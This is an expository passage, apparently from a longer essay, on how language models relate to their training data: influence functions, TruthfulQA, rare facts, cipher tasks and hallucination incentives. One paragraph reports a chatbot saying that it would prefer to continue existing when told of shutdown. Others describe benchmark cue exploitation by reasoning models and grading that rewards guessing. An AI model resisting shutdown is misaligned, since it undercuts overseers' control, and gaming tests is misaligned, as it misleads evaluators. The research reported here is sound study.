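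In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the same words appear on web pages that a user can open and check. In another, the sentence "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. In a third, OLMo correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared in its post-training data. That line would be useful in many problems, so finding it does not mean that the solution was there too.

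People also write phrases that match text they have never read. In the infini-gram test, new human writing typically matched the corpus for six tokens at a time, although the researchers had removed closely overlapping documents. Under greedy decoding, Llama 2 70B produced longer matches than human writers did, but its matches were similar in length to theirs when it sampled from its likelier tokens. A highlighted phrase is therefore weak evidence of copying unless it is much longer than the phrases people share by chance. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds did not necessarily cause the answer, and that users should not treat them as citations.

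*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found little word-for-word overlap in any language. The model's reasoning contained 86 per cent of the matched tokens, its explanation 12 per cent and its decision about 1 per cent. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference.

A failed search is also weak evidence that a model's output wasn't copied. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The tool still did well on passages of 7 tokens, but it usually missed the true source on passages longer than 15, because each new name breaks the match. To detect copied code with renamed variables, a method has to measure something other than shared words.

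### Estimating what one document changed

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, but this is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from the finished model. They approximate how much the probability of an answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training.

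For a document z and an answer whose log-probability is f, the formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L(z, θ) is its loss on the document. The symbol ∇ means a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves around the current weights. The more sharply it curves in some direction, the more a shift in that direction raises the loss on the other documents. To apply the formula, one finds how the document shifts the weights, reduces the shift in directions where the loss curves sharply, and calculates how much the remaining shift raises the probability of the answer.

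The 100 pages about Australia make a small enough case to check by hand. Suppose that a model has a single weight q, the probability of "Canberra", and that training has set it to 0.4. The gradient of log q is 1/q, or 2.5, and the gradient of the loss on a Canberra page is −2.5. The curvature H is 1/(q(1 − q)), or 4.17. So the influence of one more Canberra page is

−2.5 × (1/4.17) × (−2.5) = 1.5

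The new page is one of about a hundred, so we divide its influence by 100. The log-probability of "Canberra" rises by 0.015, which takes its probability from 40 to 40.6 per cent. Retraining on 101 pages gives 41/101, also 40.6 per cent. By the same method, one more Sydney page has an influence of −1, which lowers "Canberra" to 39.6 per cent. Every Canberra page has the same influence in this model, so nobody could single out one as the source of the answer.

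Applying this to a real model requires several approximations. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC to make the calculation possible at that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. The researchers left out the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and scanned only a fraction of the corpus, usually about ten million passages. Developers also stop training before the weights settle, so the scores describe a small adjustment around the final weights, which may differ from the effect of a full retraining.

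### From shared words to shared subjects

Grosse and colleagues compared four models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used a reply from a chatbot that, when told it would be shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the training passages that most influenced this reply included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another about a coalition government in Israel. They had little in common with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert.

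The same change appeared in mathematics. One question was about Natalia, who sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The influential passages for the smallest model included a legal document about the clips on an elevator cable, while those for the largest included a worked trigonometry problem and an explanation of how to average the number of friends in a group. English passages also had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the questions in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

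For the eight questions whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage raised the log-probability of the whole answer by more than 1, and increases above 0.1 were rare. The answers contained far more information than that, so the model must have learned them from many passages together. To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers also tested famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top passages always contained the quotation. They found no clear case of copying in the chatbot's ordinary answers, although they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler forms.

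One result fits the statistical gist view better. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much different training sentences would help a model complete the sentence stating it. Rewordings helped as long as Pfaff's name came last. A sentence that began with his name helped no more than the name alone, even though it stated the same fact. A person who had learned the fact could use it in either direction. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might teach a model to do this in ways their local estimate does not capture.

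### Sums and facts in five million documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to test whether models look up the answers to mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Scoring the entire training set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, drawn from across the set.

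Each model received 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was about the name and height of the tallest mountain, and the researchers chose the set so that each model got half of the answers right. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. Each model answered at least 80 per cent of such problems correctly, writing out its working. For every question, Ruis and colleagues ranked the 5 million documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer, first by computer and then by hand. They favoured the retrieval theory by counting an answer as found even if its steps were in different documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

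For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower factual figure. Absence from the sample does not fully explain the missing answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained steps of the working but had not ranked in the top 500.

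The documents that did rank highly often showed how to solve that kind of problem. One was JavaScript code that calculates the slope of a line as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), without specific numbers. Documents that explained the slope calculation in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions, and there was little of it for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

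This finding is hard to reconcile with the copying claim, at least for these problems, because a formula for the slope of any line is not a blurred copy of the answer for one line. It also fits the argument that storing a procedure that works for many sums reduces training loss more than storing any single result.

Ruis and colleagues also point out that the documents that matter for reasoning might be so rare that their sample missed them. They think this unlikely for problems as common as subtraction, especially since the documents they did find were so relevant. They did not examine the later training on example answers, which could have included similar problems. Contrary to their expectations, the top documents in the larger model accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, perhaps because a model has to see a fact many times before it remembers it.

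### Facts traced through a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by scoring all 365 million passages they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. For 51.5 per cent of the 5,415 facts they traced, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the fact.

A standard search formula based on shared words did much better at finding such passages, scoring 84.5 per cent. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the passages each method had found, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than two and a half times as much. The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect whether the model produces it.

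Some other passages show how the model guesses. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different man, a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model had apparently associated an Ethiopian name with Ethiopia's capital. It relied on what usually goes together in text, much as the statistical gist view would predict, rather than copying the answer from a page about the right person. This dependence on loose association weakened as the models grew and trained for longer, and the influential passages became more likely to state the fact.

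### How far to trust the scores

Influence scores are estimates, and they have done poorly in several tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because of errors in approximating the Hessian and partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. Scores can also vary by chance, since training twice on the same data can produce two different models (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the order of the data can change an example's score considerably.

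Removing the supposedly influential documents is a stricter test, and the results are mixed. Ruis and colleagues tried it on a smaller set of fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Deleting the highest-scoring tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. The scores failed to separate toxic passages from harmless ones that shared common words with them.

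In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious doubt about the findings on reasoning. They taught a model made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document stated a fact, EK-FAC found that document 70 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated the fact in different ways, EK-FAC found only 45 per cent of them, and plain word matching did better.

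The cross-entropy loss is part of the problem. The gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token the finished model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one it predicts with 50 per cent confidence, other things being equal. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which improved the results of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

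A model that can do simple arithmetic is presumably very confident about the 3 in "7 − 4 = 3", so a document with that line could get a low score even if it helped teach the model that subtraction. The absence of answers from the top 500 documents in the Cohere study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The general methods found in those documents are stronger evidence, because the shrinking gradient does not explain why the same documents help with one slope question after another. Repeating the study with the corrected scores would help settle the matter.

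### What connects a user to the authors

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi argue that a language model creates a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text. They cite Grosse and colleagues for the claim that someone with enough access to the model and the corpus can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

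For a famous quotation, this is literally right, because the top passages contain the words and the words have an author. For most answers, the connection is spread much more thinly. A great many people each contributed a little to the largest model's answer about Natalia's clips, including someone who had explained how to average numbers of friends. Farrell and Shalizi can accept this, since a market price also combines the decisions of people who never meet. But this kind of link does not show that the model copied anyone. A mathematics teacher contributes to every sum a former pupil does, even though the pupil is not copying the teacher's answers.

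Matlin and colleagues distinguish the documents that shaped an output from those that support it. A reader who wants to check a claim needs documents that support it, and an ordinary search may find these more reliably than influence scores do. An author who wants credit or payment has to show that their work shaped the output, and current methods measure this poorly. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that even in a controlled evaluation on small models, it was hard to isolate what taught a model a particular fact. Different methods can also identify different documents as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

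## Popular falsehoods and rare tasks

If the majority claim is true, a model should repeat popular falsehoods and do badly on rare subjects and tasks. Researchers have tested both predictions, and models' results have changed a lot since 2021.

### Five prompts in the spring of 2024

Waldo and Boussard state the majority claim plainly in *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024). They write that a chatbot "generates the most common response" to a question, given everything that people have asked and answered on the Internet. On their account, it outputs "grass is green" because "green" usually follows "grass is", regardless of the grass's actual colour. They compare this to crowdsourcing, and think it works well most of the time because people mostly use language to describe the world accurately. But there is little consensus on obscure or controversial subjects, so Waldo and Boussard predicted more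 hallucinations there, meaning plausible but false statements.

To test this, they gave five prompts to Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini every week from 27 March to 29 April 2024. The prompts asked for two papers on ferroelectric polarisation, four uncommon quotations from Barack Obama, an account of how Tolstoy and Dostoevsky inform Vladimir Putin's case for invading Ukraine, a three-word description of climate change, and an ending for the sentence "Israelis are". All four systems could format a citation, but they rarely got every detail right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini sometimes named scientists who had published together but credited them with a paper they had not written. Both versions of ChatGPT consistently gave accurate Obama quotations. Most of Llama's were inaccurate, and Gemini usually suggested a Google search instead.

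The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds* reported that these results confirmed the prediction, and gave Obama's "well-known quotes" as an example of a subject with broad consensus. But the prompt asked for uncommon quotations, so ChatGPT's success with them counts against the prediction, if anything. The test also had no easy, uncontroversial questions for comparison, and "Israelis are" has no correct ending to score answers against. Waldo and Boussard did not count how often any answer appeared in training text. They acknowledge that developers kept changing every system except Llama during the test.

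Even a larger test of this kind would provide little evidence for or against the majority claim, because almost any learner, including a student, makes more mistakes on obscure subjects. An invented citation is also not a common response, since probably nobody had written it before. A model that returned the most common answer would cite the most famous paper in the field. Popular falsehoods make a better test because the majority claim predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

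### Seven years of bad luck

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, built a set of 817 questions meant to produce imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability given the training text. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3, and threw out those that it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's mistakes to write another 380 without testing them.

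TruthfulQA counted an answer as true if it made no false statement, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions. A person with two minutes per question and internet access scored 94 per cent. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which the model gave 21 per cent of the time and the person 87 per cent.

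Larger models were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. This is what we would expect if models that predict human text better also predict human mistakes better.

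Odd wording could also have caused the errors, since Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong. They therefore turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, as they do on most tests. Rephrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

TruthfulQA is good evidence that early models often repeated popular falsehoods, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The 58 per cent figure comes from questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3. Smaller models scored better partly because they gave uninformative answers, like the model that described the mirror. Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding for the main results. A model that gave the truth a probability of 40 per cent, like the one trained on the 100 pages about Australia, could therefore have answered wrongly every time.

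### How the trend reversed

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that by January 2025 the most capable models were often the most truthful, and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) says that models now come close to the human score on the latest version of the benchmark.

Post-training probably explains much of the change. In 2021 Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much, and thought it more promising to fine-tune models with objectives other than imitating web text. Developers have since done so on a large scale. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. The superstition about mirrors is presumably still common on the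 web, but a current assistant is much less likely to repeat it as fact. For popular misconceptions, the majority claim fits GPT-3 much better than the assistants people use today. We can't tell from the scores whether pretraining alone can favour the truth, because testing that requires controlled training on contradictory answers.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement is real. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test has leaked into training text (contamination). A model trained on the answers could get the mirror question right by repeating them, so a high score would no longer count against the majority claim. *HalluLens* (2025) also reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

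It is also possible to do well on the multiple-choice versions without seeing the questions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on the original version by looking only at the answers, partly by picking the odd one out. The creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, but Namjoo and colleagues found cues in that too. A basic statistical classifier using only six features of an answer's wording, including its length and the number of hedges and negations, picked out true answers 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

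Negation was by far the most useful cue. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly legitimate, because the right reply to a question about a misconception is often that something doesn't happen. They also report that Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83 per cent. To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs of answers, which left 476 of the 790. Models that reason before answering may benefit most from such cues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at using the options.

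This has little effect on the 2021 finding about GPT-3, because people graded its free-text answers in the main test. But a high multiple-choice score today is weak evidence that a model is more accurate than its sources.

### Facts that few pages mention

The best early evidence on rare facts comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). Unlike Waldo and Boussard, they counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They did this for thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000, a rise of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase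 in documents.

The counts were rough. In a hand check, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. But two other results suggest that the number of documents itself matters. Human raters, who could read background text, did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many documents in the first run.

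From the trend in model size, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Small models still struggle with them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped subjects by Wikipedia page views and found that Llama 3 8B answered correctly for 5 per cent of the least popular group and 52 per cent of the most popular. But errors in which the model drew on associations with the subject also rose between these groups, from 1 per cent to 14 per cent, so popularity is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

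The largest models are quite different. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished between facts a model might miss because it never stored them and facts it stored but fails to retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played their first gig. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two of them in the reverse direction, and required the model to answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

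GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least viewed fifth of pages with its results on facts from the most viewed fifth.

| | Least viewed | Most viewed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
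| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Frequency therefore still matters in a very strong model, but less than it did in BLOOM, and it mostly affects recall rather than storage. Nearly all the rare facts here were in the weights, although the argument about limited capacity predicts that a model will lose them during training. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it recalled many facts that it had otherwise missed. Calderon and colleagues argue that the extra text helps the model find stored facts, because reasoning led to far fewer correct answers on facts it had not stored. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Grosse and colleagues had seen a similar one-way pattern with the invented president Zorald Pfaff.

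Wikipedia is an easy test of how well models know obscure subjects, since developers are likely to prioritise it in training and even its little-read pages describe fairly prominent things. A subject's rarity can also affect how well models reason about it. In *CommonWhy* (2026), the questions about famous and obscure subjects follow the same patterns of everyday causal reasoning, but even reasoning models did worse on the obscure ones.

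Kandpal and colleagues found that a search tool made models depend less on how often a fact appears in their training data. The improvement is incomplete because many search systems use neural networks to find documents, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that these networks are also worse at finding pages on rare subjects.

### Feed the cot

Rarity should matter less for skills than for facts, since a person who can move each letter of a message back 13 places can also move each one back 2. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this kind of task to look for traces of next-word prediction where frequency shouldn't matter.

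In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. Rot-2 is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer in Internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13. Given the same sentence in rot-2, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

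Accuracy also depended on how likely the message was. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the words of those versions to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13 per cent of the very unlikely ones.

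Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. For a given piece of cipher text,

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that message is in ordinary writing. If the model applied the cipher perfectly, only one message would fit and the second factor wouldn't matter. But if the model is even slightly unsure of the letters, more likely messages have an advantage.

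Take the message "feed the cot". With a shift of 2 it becomes "hggf vjg eqv". Suppose that a model has worked out the first two words and is unsure of the last. It gives "eqv" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "cot" and 0.01 if the word is "cat", because it occasionally muddles a letter. After "feed the", suppose that "cat" is 500 times as likely as "cot". The two words then have these weights:

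cot: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

cat: 0.01 × 500 = 5

The model gives "cat" a probability of 5/5.9, or about 85 per cent, and gets the message wrong although it reads the letters fairly well. If the message had been "feed the cat", the same imprecise reading would have produced the right answer. If the model had more practice with the cipher, as it might with rot-13, and the 0.01 fell to 0.001, the weight of "cat" would fall to 0.5 and "cot" would become the more likely answer, at 64 per cent. A model is therefore more likely to be right when the task is common or the answer is likely, and it needs less skill at the task when the answer is likely.

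McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does. They found the same pattern in other tasks. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

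These results support a weaker version of the majority claim. Frequency pulled answers towards likely text even where the task had only one right answer. But the wrong answers were not popular ones, since the sentence about cake was not a common saying. And 13 per cent of the shuffled sentences still came out right, although such sentences almost certainly appear nowhere on the web. McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

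### The same ciphers in reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1 decoded 92 per cent of the messages in the most likely group and 47 per cent in the least likely. Both scores are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

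The effect of rare tasks had shrunk much more. Earlier models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. Its scores were also nearly equal on other pairs of common and rare tasks. The tasks might have become too easy, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the message was unlikely. For acronyms and ciphers, it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same.

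Two works from 2026 still found the effect, though both tested models weaker than the best of that year. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions improved accuracy most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained how to handle letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and measured the probability each model assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, but every model had strong preferences. These preferences differed between models more than we would expect if they simply reflected how common each shift is on the web.

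The frequency effect persists in reasoning models, but its size depends heavily on the task. For Wikipedia facts in Gemini 3 Pro, it is about 12 points after reasoning. For o1, it ranged from almost nothing on acronyms to 45 points on unlikely cipher messages. The 45-point figure probably overstates the difficulty for later systems. An assistant that can run code can decode any message with any shift in a few lines of Python, and the program works equally well on "cot" and "cat".

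### Birthdays that appear once

Frequency also helps explain why models invent things. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

These three different dates are unlikely to come from a popular falsehood about Kalai's birthday or to reflect a majority view. Kalai and colleagues show that such errors would arise even if every statement in the training text were true. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern. It begins with the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only one about their subject. If a fifth of the statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears just once, the singleton rate is 20 per cent.

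The rate helps estimate how many questions will be about people who don't appear in the training data at all. Someone who saw many bird species only once during a week of watching should expect to see plenty of new ones the next week. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next observation being something new is roughly the share of past observations that were of something seen exactly once. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, about a fifth of further questions about birthdays will concern people missing from that data. Writers who mention a birthday normally give the date and seldom say that they don't know it. A base model that has learned this pattern will usually give a date for these people too, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

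For birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its cross-entropy loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

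The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of human writing. Post-training can make a model behave more like this. It has reduced popular misconceptions, but models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. Training with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive if it rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer.

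"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent sure can then expect to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, while one that is 50 per cent sure can expect to lose 4, and one that guesses a birthday at random can expect to lose even more.

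Kalai and colleagues base this part of their argument on incentives and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compare the results. But if they are right, some of the false statements that chatbots make today come from how developers test the models, and cleaning up the training text would not remove those statements.

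## Training a model on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on equal numbers of right and wrong answers to test whether pretraining alone can favour the truth. The subject was mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

### Five thousand problems, each solved twice

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, all worked in steps. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions follow the same prompt in the same style, so a model can't use their source to distinguish them, as it could with the encyclopedia pages and chat posts about Australia.

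One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The wrong solution to this problem might have an error in the last step that gives 2x + 11, and the wrong solution to the next problem would have an unrelated error. In the other version, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type follow a single false rule. For example, if the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5, and the final answer is 2x + 5.

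Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, four times at each size, and measured the probabilities they gave to the right and wrong solutions. If only frequency in the training data matters, the right solutions should get half the probability.

### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, which is about the average for this corpus. A model that matches frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. If it can't predict which error will appear, it divides the other 0.5 evenly among all 12, so each gets about 0.04. The right answer is then twelve times as probable as any one wrong answer, although the wrong answers together are just as probable as the right one.

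Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written for each problem, and added up their probabilities. This gives a corrected share:

corrected share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2) + … + P(wrong n))

Its neutral value is 50 per cent. A model that matches the frequencies in its corpus scores 50 per cent whether it has memorized the particular error there or spreads its probability over all possible errors. The table compares the two measures.

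| Parameters | Random errors: single comparisons won | Random errors: corrected share | One false rule: corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The usual measure shows every model strongly favouring the right answer over random errors. The corrected share shows a preference only in the largest model, where the right answer is 9 points above neutral, compared with 37 on the usual measure.

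The low figures for the smaller models don't mean that they favour errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions at all, the smallest still gave the right ones only 64.1 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest. This effect could hide a weak preference for the truth. In a second corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million parameters already showed the preference, and it reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

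### Scattered errors and consistent ones

When one false rule produced all the errors, the right answers had no advantage at any size. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions are shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares are between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. After training on an equal mix of real paragraphs and copies that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", models gave the real paragraph the higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons.

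The contrast is sharper when wrong answers outnumber right ones. When there were four random errors for every right solution, frequency matching would give the right one 20 per cent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 per cent. When one false rule produced 80 per cent of the solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 90 per cent of comparisons.

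The truth claim therefore holds for most of the consistent errors Krestnikov tested, but not for scattered ones, where the model gives the right answer somewhat more probability than its frequency would justify. Popular superstitions are closer to consistent errors. For example, nearly everyone who thinks a broken mirror brings bad luck says it lasts seven years.

A model with no preference of its own can also favour the correct answer when errors are scattered, because the correct answer may still be the most common one. Suppose that 40 of 100 pages about Australia name Canberra as the capital, and the other 60 are divided equally among six other cities. A frequency-matching model gives Canberra a probability of 40 per cent and each of the other cities 10 per cent. At temperature 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to 73 per cent, and greedy decoding picks it every time. A similar effect could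 help a model trained on weak players' chess games, if their mistakes differ.

This probably partly explains another of Krestnikov's results. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with a false rule. Waldo and Boussard attribute chatbots' successes to the accuracy of most writing, but a model can also be right where most writers are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways.

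### When a model can learn which error comes next

Nobody can predict a random slip from the problem, unlike an error that follows a false rule. To test whether predictability is what matters, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied only how the program picked its wrong answers.

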